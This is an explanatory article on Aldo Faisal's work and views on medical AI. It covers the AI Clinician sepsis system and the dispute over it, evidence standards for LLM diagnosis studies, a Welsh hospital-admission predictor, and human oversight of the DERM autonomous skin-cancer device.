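# Aldo Faisal on trustworthy AI in medicine and its regulation

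## Who Aldo Faisal is and what he has built

Aldo Faisal is Professor of AI and Neuroscience at Imperial College London. His research group builds AI systems for medicine, and he comments in the press on how hospitals and regulators should treat them. His best-known work is the AI Clinician, a program that suggests drug doses for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ damage. Since 2025 he has also led Nightingale AI, a project to train a general model on many kinds of patient data.

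Faisal also holds the Chair in Digital Health at the University of Bayreuth in Germany and sits on the German Ethics Council, which advises the German government and parliament, according to Schenker's *Interview Of The Week*, an interview with him for The Innovator. The federal government appointed him to the council in 2024. He directs AI4Health, a centre that trains doctoral students in AI for healthcare with money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British public research funder. Schenker puts the value of Faisal's UKRI centres at $60 million. At Imperial, he is a co-director for Human and Artificial Intelligence in the School of Convergence Science, according to Mundell (2026) in *AI in healthcare*, a feature for the university's enterprise office.

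Some of Faisal's most direct statements come through the Science Media Centre, a British press office that gathers scientists' comments on new research and passes them to journalists. A typical example is its *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, from 30 April 2026, in which five academics commented on a paper in the journal Science. The paper was about a large language model (an AI system trained on text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions in prose) that had attempted doctors' reasoning tasks. Faisal answered several questions in a few sentences each, from the quality of the research to whether people should diagnose themselves with a chatbot. These quick reactions to other people's papers give his position more fully than his reasons for it. He has more room to explain himself in interviews. His scientific papers go into the most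 depth, but they have many authors, so they give a team's position.

### Companies and other interests

The Science Media Centre prints contributors' declared interests under their comments. In April 2026, Faisal declared that he leads Nightingale AI. His declaration did not include his companies, two of which he had named to Schenker.

The first is Ethomix, which uses wearable sensors and AI to measure how a disease progresses, so that drug trials can be smaller and shorter. Faisal told Schenker that with this method, a trial of a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, could use 16 patients instead of 150, and one for Friedreich's ataxia, a rare genetic disorder, could use nine instead of 60. The second company develops the AI Clinician commercially. Faisal said it had a chief executive from San Francisco and was in "stealth mode", meaning it had not yet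 launched publicly. He said its market was hospitals, drug companies and health systems worldwide.

In the AI Clinician papers of 2018 and 2019, Faisal declared funding from Fresenius Kabi, which sells intravenous drugs and infusion equipment. One of his co-authors worked for Philips Healthcare, which supplied the records for the system's main test.

Ethomix has little bearing on what Faisal says about chatbots or hospital software. The AI Clinician company is more relevant, because any rule on how much proof a treatment-advice system needs will also apply to its product. Nightingale AI is relevant when he argues that Europe should build its own open models, because he is building one.

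Faisal also told Schenker about an algorithm trained and tested on the records of millions of patients in Wales. It uses six indicators, including age, gender, economic status and the timing of a person's contacts with the health service, to predict who will enter hospital within three months. He said it was about 80 per cent accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without more detail, because most people stay out of hospital in any three-month period, and a program that predicted "no admission" for everyone would probably be right more often.

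### How the AI Clinician works

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published in Nature Medicine in 2018. Faisal was one of the paper's two corresponding authors. The paper addresses an old problem, which is that nobody knows the right doses of sepsis treatment for a particular patient. Doctors treat the falling blood pressure of sepsis with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment starves the organs of blood, but too much fluid is also harmful. Guidelines give advice only for patients in general.

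The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. The resulting set of rules, one action for each situation, is called a "policy". Trial and error on real patients would be indefensible, so the AI Clinician learned from records of what doctors had already done.

Those records came from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital. The team took up to 72 hours of each patient's data from around the onset of sepsis and cut it into four-hour blocks, each described by 48 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted similar blocks into 750 groups. These groups are the "states", and the only information the system uses about a patient at any moment is which state they are in. The actions are the 25 combinations of five dose levels of fluid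 and five of vasopressor (none, then four bands of increasing size).

The next step was counting. For each state and each action, the team worked out how often patients had moved to every other state in the following block, or to one of two end points, death and discharge. They left out moves that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the system away from treatments that doctors hardly ever gave. Survival to 90 days earned a reward of +100 and death a penalty of −100. An improvement in blood pressure along the way earned nothing. The value of taking action a in state s is then:

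Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every next state s′. T is the probability of moving there, estimated from counts, R is the reward on arrival, and V is the value of following the policy from that state onward. The discount γ was 0.99, so a late death weighed nearly as much as an early one. The algorithm starts from a random policy, computes these values, switches each state to the action with the highest Q, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The result is a table with one recommended pair of doses for each of the 750 states.

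The team built 500 versions from different samples of the Boston data, picked the one with the best worst-case score, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units in the Philips database. On the scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' actual treatment had an estimated median value of 56.9 and the AI policy 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients had received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and would have received them 30 per cent of the time on its advice. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those it recommended.

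If survival counts +100 and death −100, and one ignores the discount, a score of 56.9 corresponds roughly to 22 deaths per hundred patients and 84.5 to 8. Actual hospital mortality in the test records was 16.4 per cent, so the scores are only a loose guide to deaths. Digital Health's news story *Imperial College scientists create AI system to help treat sepsis* (2018) made a bolder claim, that the system matched or beat the human doctors' decision 98 per cent of the time. No doctor had yet treated anyone on the system's advice, so "beat" could only mean a higher score by the team's own estimate.

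### Why old records are a hard test

Sicker patients get more treatment, so in any hospital database high doses go together with death, even where the doses helped. A program can correct for this only if it has the information that the doctors acted on. Faisal co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a commentary whose first question for any such study is whether the program has that information. Its example is a patient's existing heart condition, which a doctor or an AI would need to know about to choose a vasopressor dose well.

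The same difficulty affects the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the system's. When a doctor gives far more than a moderate suggested dose, the patient is often not responding to treatment and may die regardless. Martin-Loeches and Zhang (2026), in *Precision medicine in sepsis*, warn that models trained on prescribing patterns may reproduce this confusion between the effects of illness and the effects of treatment, and fail to estimate what a different treatment would have achieved.

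There is also a shortage of relevant patients. To score a policy that nobody has followed, the team used weighted importance sampling, which weights each past patient by how well the real treatment agreed with the AI's. For each four-hour block, the method divides the probability that the AI policy would have chosen the dose actually given by the probability that the doctors would have chosen it, then multiplies the results. If the policy always picked a single action, one disagreement would reduce a patient's weight to zero, so the team assumed that the AI follows its own advice 99 per cent of the time and spreads the last 1 per cent over the other 24 actions. Even so, one disagreement cuts the numerator by a factor of nearly 2,400, and an average record has about 14 blocks. Doctors in the test database gave close to the suggested amount of vasopressor 58 per cent of the time, and of fluid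 only 36 per cent. The estimate of 84.5 therefore depends heavily on a small minority of patients whose doctors happened to do almost what the system would have advised.

### The dispute of 2019

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), researchers at Emory University and Georgia Tech, attacked the paper on this ground in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They began with one of its charts, in which the team had also scored a policy of giving no drugs at all. In most of the 500 versions, that policy scored higher than the real doctors. They argued that a method that ranks doing nothing above intensive care has something wrong with it. They thought the problem was that the doctors' score includes very sick patients who died despite good care, while the AI's score mostly leaves such patients out, because the AI would have treated them differently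 and their weight drops to almost nothing. The AI could therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors in the hard cases.

They also objected to the design. Blood pressure can collapse and recover within one four-hour block, so the record may show a normal average next to a vasopressor dose. The system might then learn to give the drug to patients who do not need it. They built their own version with one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In the case they printed, this version recommended nothing for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

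Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, with Faisal again a corresponding author. They wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and that the 2018 paper had called for prospective testing, meaning tests planned in advance on current patients. They objected that the rebuilt version was a different model trained on a narrower group of patients, and that the printed case was cherry-picked. They were right that the case shows little about the original model. However, Jeter and colleagues had asked for the code in October 2018 and received a link only in February 2019, days before they published.

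The team replied that the scoring method can evaluate the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. This explains the strange result, but it also implies that the method can score a policy too highly because of the patients it selects. The team argued that the AI policy avoids this problem because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, so its score cannot come mainly from untreated patients. That answers the simplest form of the objection, but the AI's score could still come disproportionately from patients who were somewhat less ill than they looked in the data.

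The team's reply included two informative checks, though neither settles the matter. The team simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in reality. The simulation therefore reproduces what doctors did, where records are plentiful, but it has had no such test where the AI's advice differs from what they did. The team also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237, nearly a third, at most 5 per cent had received it.

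Komorowski and colleagues had a stronger argument for using survival as the only reward. They cited trials as evidence that treatment aimed at improving short-term readings, such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels, can lead to worse long-term survival. They also acknowledged a weakness in the finding on matched doses. Because the original chart averaged each patient's doses, someone who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little counted as having followed the advice perfectly. They also said that this first model could have learnt some incorrect decisions.

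The first author has since raised a broader worry about such data in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint that Faisal did not co-write. It points out that earlier treatment decisions shape the outcomes in old records. Some of the patients who died were at the natural end of their lives, and a model that treats every death as a failure of treatment will lean towards more aggressive care. The 2018 team had tried to limit this problem by excluding patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, which they inferred from vasopressors ending shortly before death.

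### From records to hospitals

The team next worked on safety and on getting the system to run in British hospitals. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined the AI Clinician against four defined hazards in sepsis treatment. Other studies looked at how doctors respond to its advice. A first hospital study, XP1, received its ethics opinion in January 2022. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the study was to run the system in two NHS trusts in "shadow mode", with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty. The planned enrolment was 15 patients, according to Decentrialz's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, a copy of the registry entry.

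The second study, XP2, was to put the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units, three at Imperial College Healthcare and one at University College London Hospitals. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a target of 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, and describes the study as a feasibility test ahead of a large randomised trial. The measures listed in MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study* concern the doctors: whether they find the suggested dose too high or too low, would change their prescription, and would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* shows that the sponsor last updated the entry in February 2023, and the study's status is now "unknown". The team appears to have published no results from it.

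In April 2026 Mundell reported that the AI Clinician was installed in four UK hospitals and was "routinely offering doctors treatment recommendations" in conditions such as sepsis. It is therefore a decision support system, which leaves the treatment decision to a clinician. Mundell does not name the hospitals, so it is unclear whether they include the XP2 sites, and gives no figures on how often doctors follow the advice or how their patients fare. There appears to be no published randomised trial comparing patients treated with and without the system. Imperial and the Children's Hospital of Orange County in California are adapting it for critically ill children.

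## What evidence he asks for before a medical AI is used

Faisal asks for prospective trials when he judges other people's systems, though the AI Clinician lacks one. On 30 April 2026 he told the Science Media Centre that an AI second opinion at triage, where staff first sort emergency patients by urgency, "could be valuable, but only after prospective trials show real benefit".

A developer who says that a medical AI works can mean four things: it answers vignettes (written descriptions of patients' cases) well, it works on the patients of the hospital that wants to use it, it helps clinicians make better decisions, or it leaves patients healthier. A model can succeed at any of these and fail at the next. Faisal accepts that models answer vignettes well. He said that good results on Boston cases are little evidence of how a model will do with a patient in London, and that the field has only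 now reached the question of whether AI improves a clinician's decisions. His answer on benefit to patients was "We are not there yet."

### What the Boston team tested

Faisal was commenting on *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), a paper in Science in which Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models in six experiments. In the five that used prepared cases, the team compared the scores of a preview version of o1 with scores from earlier studies.

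| Test | o1-preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 143 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine | Correct diagnosis in its list for 78%, and in first place for 52% | On 70 of the puzzles, exact or very close diagnosis for 89%, against 73% for the older GPT-4 |
| 20 teaching cases, marked on written reasoning | Full marks on 78 of 80 answers | Senior doctors 28 of 80, junior doctors 16 of 72 |
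| 5 vignettes on what to do next for a patient | Median score 89% | GPT-4 42%, doctors with GPT-4 41%, doctors without it 34% |
| 6 diagnostic vignettes that nobody has published | Median score 97% | GPT-4 92%, doctors with GPT-4 76%, doctors without it 74% |
| 5 cases on estimating the probability of a disease | Slightly better than GPT-4 | 553 practitioners, whose estimates varied much more |

The sixth experiment used real emergency patients. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the team drew 80 people at random from two weeks of arrivals at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, all of whom the hospital had admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. The final paper covers 76 of them. For each patient, the team copied text from the record at triage, at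 the emergency doctor's examination and at admission. The team gave the same text to the full o1 model, another OpenAI model and two specialists in internal medicine, and kept the top five possible diagnoses from each.

Two other doctors had already worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits. They then scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them, and a 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close. Software had put all the lists into the same format to hide their source. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or a machine, one grader answered "can't tell" 84 per cent of the time and the other 94 per cent.

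| Correct out of 76 | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

At triage, o1 beat one physician by nine patients and the other by thirteen. With 76 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from 56 to 77 per cent for o1, from 44 to 66 for the first physician and from 39 to 61 for the second. The difference could still be real even though these ranges overlap, because all three were given the same cases, and the team's statistical analysis showed significant differences at the first two stages. But the size of the advantage is very uncertain. At the admission stage, o1 was two patients ahead of the better physician, while the two physicians were seven patients apart.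 Two physicians are too few to represent doctors in general, and neither was an emergency specialist.

Faisal called the evaluation "exemplary", citing the many physician baselines, the blinded comparisons on real cases and the validated scoring. The emergency experiment deserves that praise more than the other five. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd points out that those five compared scores for the model's new answers with scores that other graders had given doctors years before. The change of graders could explain some of the 55-point gap between o1-preview and unaided doctors on the next-step vignettes.

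### Whether the benchmarks are used up

Faisal said he thinks medical AI has saturated its benchmarks, the fixed sets of test cases used to score and compare systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that their scores no longer show which is better. He is clearly right about some of the tests, since 78 full marks out of 80 or a median of 97 per cent leaves almost no room for higher scores.

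Other results leave plenty of room for improvement. The preview model put the correct diagnosis first in only about half of the journal's puzzles, and o1 missed the diagnosis of one emergency patient in three at triage. In the teaching cases, the model identified a median of 92 per cent of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider early. That was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors. Faisal called the trajectory "unambiguous", with each generation beating the last. Brodeur and colleagues are more careful, and list the cannot-miss diagnoses and the unpublished vignettes as places where they found no robust improvement over older models. On the vignettes, the reason may be that GPT-4 had already scored 92 per cent, which left little room to improve.

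A high score may also reflect the marking scheme. allenlimd shows that one question about unexplained weight loss offered 19 points across 22 possible items and deducted nothing for needless tests. An abdominal scan earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient could afford food. In one of the journal's puzzles, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who had Crohn's disease, and the graders still marked the plan "helpful". This is a serious flaw in a measure of medical judgement, because unnecessary tests cost money and can hurt people. But it does not fully explain the model's lead. GPT-4 could also have gained from long lists, yet it scored 42 per cent on the next-step vignettes, compared with 89 for o1-preview. The objection applies less to the emergency experiment, where nobody could get credit for more than five diagnoses.

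A second paper from 2026 is less favourable to the models. According to a summary by the research company M3 Global Research, Rao and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early, while several are still possible, and concluded that the models are not ready to make clinical decisions alone. Newer models may do better. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, nineteen months before the Science paper came out.

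### His three limitations

Faisal's first complaint was that the study used only text, with "no imaging, no ECG, no patient in front of you". The authors say the same. The model did have some of this information second-hand, from written scan reports in the records. By the time of admission, the records also contained a doctor's assessment and plan, so part of the task was to judge whether a colleague's conclusion was right. This may be one reason the model and the physicians performed so similarly. A system that had to question and examine the patient itself would face a much harder job.

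He also said that "the cases were curated for teaching" and that real data are messy. That is a fair description of most of the material, but not of the records of the 76 emergency patients, which the team used unaltered and which Faisal had praised a few answers earlier as "real ER cases". Brodeur and colleagues themselves warn that scores on tidied-up cases may overstate how well a model handles ordinary records, and their results fit that warning. The preview model found an exact or very close diagnosis in 89 per cent of a set of famously difficult puzzles, while o1 did so for 67 per cent of ordinary patients at triage. The comparison is rough, since the model could list any number of diagnoses for the puzzles, but a journal's account of a case includes the clues needed to solve it, and a triage note may not.

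The last limitation was that o1 is a closed model. OpenAI keeps its parameters and training data secret, so nobody outside the company can check whether the model had already seen the test cases. The team looked for signs of this by comparing o1's results on puzzles published before and after its training data ended. The model solved 79.8 per cent of the earlier puzzles and 73.5 per cent of the later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey who also commented for the Science Media Centre, concluded that the model was unlikely to have seen the cases, but that only a prospective study could rule it out. This is much less of a worry for the emergency patients, because their records are private.

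Faisal gave "a 78-year-old in a London emergency department with a head injury" as an example of a patient about whom we learn little from the study. His point is even stronger than he made it, because the team included only patients admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. That left out everyone who went home and probably most people with serious injuries. Some evidence suggests that the models can also perform well outside Boston. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis*, researchers tested five models on the records of 154 emergency patients at a hospital of Zhejiang University in China. The best model got the main diagnosis right for 90 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for 15 junior doctors. The models would still need to be tested in London, which is what local validation means. Faisal also argued for models trained on British and European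 data, but those would need the same test.

### Doctors as the yardstick

Physician baselines let a reader compare a model with doctors, who also make mistakes, instead of with perfection. In the Boston results, the model missed a third of diagnoses at triage, while two experienced doctors given the same notes missed 45 and 50 per cent. Without the doctors' figures, the model's error rate would make it seem unusable.

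There is no single human error rate to compare with, though, so anyone who quotes a figure for doctors' accuracy needs to say which doctors were tested, what they knew and who marked them. The same two Boston physicians were right for 50 to 55 per cent of patients at triage and 70 to 79 per cent at admission. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, the doctors reached 92 per cent and three versions of ChatGPT reached 97 to 99 per cent, but the researchers saw no clear evidence that the models were better at diagnosis. The task matters as well. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* covers 1,000 emergency visits with a realistic mix of patients. Junior doctors were right about whether to admit someone 83 per cent of the time, while GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, was right only 43 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers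 worded the request.

Average rates also don't show which patients the model and the doctor get wrong. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield complained that the Science paper doesn't analyse this, which leaves open the possibility that the model's errors fall mainly on elderly people or those who speak little English. A second opinion is also more useful when the model and the doctor miss different patients. Although o1 and the first physician had almost equal scores at admission, the pair could do much better than either alone if their errors were on different patients, but would gain little if they were on the same ones.

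### From a good answer to a better decision

The Boston team did not give o1 to any doctor. The paper's closest evidence on doctors using AI comes from two earlier randomised trials of GPT-4, which supplied the doctors' scores for the next-step vignettes and the unpublished diagnostic vignettes. In each trial, some doctors could consult GPT-4 and others had only conventional resources such as reference works and internet searches.

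On the next-step vignettes, doctors' median score was 34 per cent without GPT-4 and 41 per cent with it, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored alone. Xing took this as a sign that doctors may unconsciously defer to the AI. In the diagnostic trial, however, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, while doctors who could consult it scored 76, two points above those who could not. Those doctors plainly did not copy GPT-4's answers, and they would have scored higher if they had. Doctors can evidently rely on a model too much or too little, and nobody can tell which from the model's own score. Faisal said that the Science paper does not address over-reliance, which is true of its new experiments, although the older figures it reprints are relevant. He has also told Mundell that people "may trust AI too much".

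Others who commented also wanted trials. Carneiro objected to the press release, which had described the AI as better than doctors at "emergency room decisions" when the task was to write a list of diagnoses afterwards. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist at the University of Birmingham, said that diagnosis from written information is a small part of most doctors' work. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist at the University of Edinburgh, was more specific than Faisal about what a trial should measure: better decisions, less harm, fewer unnecessary tests and safe working in busy clinics. Counting unnecessary tests would catch a fault that the marking scheme did not penalise. Hopkins and Cornelisse, who wrote the commentary that Science printed with the paper, also want success to be measured by patient outcomes, according to Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks*.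 The paper also calls for prospective trials.

### The predictor that is "80 per cent accurate"

Accuracy alone does not make a model useful. Faisal told Schenker that his Welsh admission predictor was 80 per cent accurate, but that it was an open question whether to tell people they were at risk, since "one of the five would be annoyed".

The share of wrong predictions would be far higher among the people who receive a warning. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 people will enter hospital in the next three months. If the program has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, it flags 80 per cent of those who will be admitted. If its specificity is also 80 per cent, it clears 80 per cent of those who will not. It then flags 40 of the 50 and 190 of the other 950. Of the 230 people with a warning, only 40, or about one in six, go into hospital, and the other 190 have worried needlessly.

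The study behind the program appeared in The Lancet Digital Health and used the records of 1.37 million patients. In *AI research may identify risk of emergency hospitalisation from admin data*, an Imperial news item, Raileanu calls the program's accuracy "remarkable" but gives no sensitivity, specificity or admission rate. Figures from another Welsh study suggest that 50 in 1,000 is too high for the general population. In *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (2018), Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues counted about 0.165 emergency admissions per person per year, or about 41 per 1,000 people every three months. Some patients were admitted more than once, so the number of people admitted was lower. If the rate were 20 per 1,000, the same program would flag 212 people, and 16 of them, about one in 13, would be admitted.

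A list like that could still help a general practitioner (GP) decide whom to ring first, because the people on it are several times more likely than average to end up in hospital. But the calls might not do any good. Snooks and colleagues had already tested this in Wales with an older predictor called PRISM, which used 37 variables to score each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the coming year. They gave it to 32 general practices in a random order, so that they could compare each practice before and after getting it, and practices that had it with those still waiting. The trial covered 230,099 people.

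Emergency admissions rose by about 1 per cent, visits to emergency departments by 3 per cent and outpatient visits by 5 per cent, and the health service spent £76 more per patient. Patients who answered a survey reported somewhat better physical health but slightly lower satisfaction, and the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of benefit. The practices had not used the tool much. Each logged in about eight times on average, and most printed out lists to meet the terms of a payment scheme. The trial is therefore evidence about giving busy practices a risk score. A better predictor with a better plan for acting on it might do more, but greater accuracy alone would not have fixed these problems.

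Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* that Wales stopped its planned roll-out because of this result. They know of no high-quality study showing that such tools work. Their follow-up in England will include interviews with patients about how they would react to being told their score, the question Faisal raised.

An accurate prediction can harm patients. Harrison described how in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, a set of comments from April 2025 to which Faisal did not contribute. Suppose a hospital predicts who will recover badly from a knee replacement and gives its scarce physiotherapy to the others. The patients with poor predictions then do recover badly, partly because they got less help, and the model looks accurate. A useful prediction can also look wrong.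 If a model warns that a patient will be admitted to hospital and the GP acts to prevent it, the prediction counts as an error. Once doctors are using a tool, its accuracy no longer reliably shows whether it helps, which is a strong reason to insist on trials that measure patients' health.

### "A clinical trial at the touch of a button"

Imperial's School of Convergence Science is building a digital health testbed where developers could try out algorithms. Faisal described the aim to Mundell in April 2026 as "a clinical trial at the touch of a button". He appears to have discussed the same project with Schenker, under the name European Testbed in Digital Health. Developers would get access to a very large secure data environment, a controlled computer system where researchers analyse patient records without taking them away. Developers could test an algorithm on several countries' health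 systems at once and get advice on regulation and on how people would use the product.

This would make local validation on stored records much quicker. A developer could learn within days that a model trained in Boston does badly in London, or that it fails with older patients, which is the analysis Xing found missing. But stored records cannot show what a doctor would have done with the model's advice or, as with the AI Clinician, how patients would have fared under different treatment. By the standard Faisal set in April 2026, such a test would come before a prospective trial and could not replace one.

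The testbed could come closer to his standard if it were connected to working hospitals. The PRISM trial suggests which parts of a trial could be done at the push of a button. Snooks and colleagues followed patients through anonymised records that the health service already collected, so they did not need to ask each person for consent or contact them again for the main results. Installing the software, training staff and waiting for outcomes took far longer, and their data cover 20 months.

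Trials that measure patients' health often have to be very large, so cheap follow-up would be valuable. Faisal leads digital health research at Imperial-X, an AI initiative at the university. Imperial-X says that digital health technologies show positive results in trials but need larger effects. Small effects take many patients to detect. If 5 per cent of emergency patients died and an AI second opinion cut that to 4.5 per cent, a simple trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Automatic data collection could make a trial of that size affordable, but hospitals would still have to agree to use the tool for some patients and withhold it from others.

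## Human oversight, staged release and regulation

A decision support system such as the AI Clinician leaves the decision to a doctor, while an autonomous system's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. The same software can be either, since one hospital may have a doctor review every result while another lets the program discharge patients without review.

In his comments on hospital medicine, Faisal mostly favours decision support. In April 2026 he told the Science Media Centre that AI was not ready to overtake emergency doctors, whose work includes resuscitation, judgement under uncertainty and "talking to frightened families". When he warned Mundell about trusting AI too much, he was talking about the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT. But he also expects more autonomy in narrow tasks, such as a system that checks for skin cancer without a doctor, for which he gave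 a figure of 99.5 per cent.

Skin checks are better suited to automation than emergency medicine is, because they involve one question about one lesion, a biopsy can later show whether the answer was right, and designers can make the software err on the side of caution. Faisal's hopes for Nightingale AI go well beyond such tasks. He told Mundell that the NHS could use it to project the health of every citizen, detect undiagnosed type 1 diabetes, "and take action". It is unclear from this whether a clinician would approve the action first.

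### The skin-cancer system

The product is almost certainly DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the British company Skin Analytics. In February 2025 it received a Class III CE mark, which allows its sale in the European Union. Class III is the strictest class for medical devices. Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* describes it as the first AI that may legally detect cancer without oversight. According to its *Regulatory Certification*, the company had earlier obtained a UKCA mark, the British equivalent, in Class IIa, two classes lower.

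Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens on a smartphone. The algorithm, which does not change with new cases, assigns the lesion to one of seven types, and picks the more serious type if it finds features of two. If the label is "benign", the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to watch for. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. DERM can therefore send a patient home without a dermatologist's review, but it cannot order an operation. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for it, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles.

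NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to adopt, allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, 2025). The same guidance required a health professional to check the results of people with black or brown skin, because the studies had included very few of them. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NICE's committee had at first recommended only more research. NHS England advises hospitals to obtain patients' consent and to consider having a clinician check the results before they move to autonomous use. By June 2026, 24 NHS hospitals were using DERM and it had assessed more than 230,000 patients, according to Skin Analytics (2026).

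Faisal's 99.5 per cent is probably DERM's negative predictive value, the share of lesions labelled benign that are benign. In February 2025 the company reported 99.8 per cent for "ruling out cancer", against 98.9 per cent for dermatologists. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a later poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues at the company, reports a negative predictive value of 99.5 per cent for all skin cancers. Its data run to November 2025, after Faisal's remark, so he must have got the number elsewhere.

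A high negative predictive value is easy to reach when cancer is rare. NICE reports that only 6 per cent of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so a program that called every lesion benign would have a negative predictive value of 94 per cent. Suppose 1,000 people have one lesion each and 60 of them have cancer. A system with 95 per cent sensitivity and 42 per cent specificity, the specificity the company assumed in its economic model, would label 398 lesions benign and be wrong about three. Its negative predictive value would be 99.2 per cent, although it would miss one cancer in 20.

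The poster reports somewhat better sensitivities, at about 97 to 98 per cent for the three main skin cancers. That still implies roughly 200 misses among 9,643 cancers, although a dermatologist gave every lesion in the study a second read. When a benign-looking lesion was not biopsied, the study treated the dermatologist's opinion as the correct diagnosis, so a cancer that both the software and the dermatologist missed would have counted as a correct result.

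### What a second reader catches

Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that the DERM software assessed at a hospital department in north-west England, over three months from November 2024. They compared the software's labels and the dermatologists' diagnoses with biopsy results.

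| Among lesions with a biopsy | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancer | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 21% | 61% |
| Exact diagnosis correct | 28.6% | 61.6% |

The first row favours DERM because it counts only the diagnosis that the dermatologist listed first, and the dermatologists had been suspicious enough to send all of these lesions for biopsy or removal. The specificity is lower than it would be across all patients, because obviously harmless lesions never get a biopsy. NICE cites specificities of 70 to 73 per cent from two other NHS trusts.

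The hospital did not let DERM discharge patients without a dermatologist's review. Dermatologists looked at images of 311 lesions for which the software had given a result and had not recommended an appointment. They cleared 231 for discharge and called patients in about the other 80, of which 35 were biopsied. Four lesions that DERM had labelled benign were cancers: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. Four misses in 311 would give a negative predictive value of 98.7 per cent at best, but with so few cases the true value could be anywhere from about 97 to 99.6 per cent, so the study does not contradict the company's figure.

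So the doctor in the loop did catch errors, but 20 patients were recalled for each cancer found. NICE's assessors estimated that a second reader would raise sensitivity from 95 to about 98 per cent, or about two more cancers found per 1,000 referrals in the example above. In two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40 to 50 per cent of the discharges that DERM proposed. Overturning so many uses up much of the time the software was supposed to free, in a specialty with 441,000 patients waiting. Some of those patients have painful skin diseases, and a longer wait harms them too. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that it may be too early to remove the human check, but they did not study the costs.

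### Doctors who receive AI advice

A dermatologist can judge the photograph independently, and a biopsy can settle a disagreement. An intensive-care doctor has no such test for a suggested drug dose. Faisal co-wrote two simulation studies of how doctors respond to these suggestions, both published in npj Digital Medicine.

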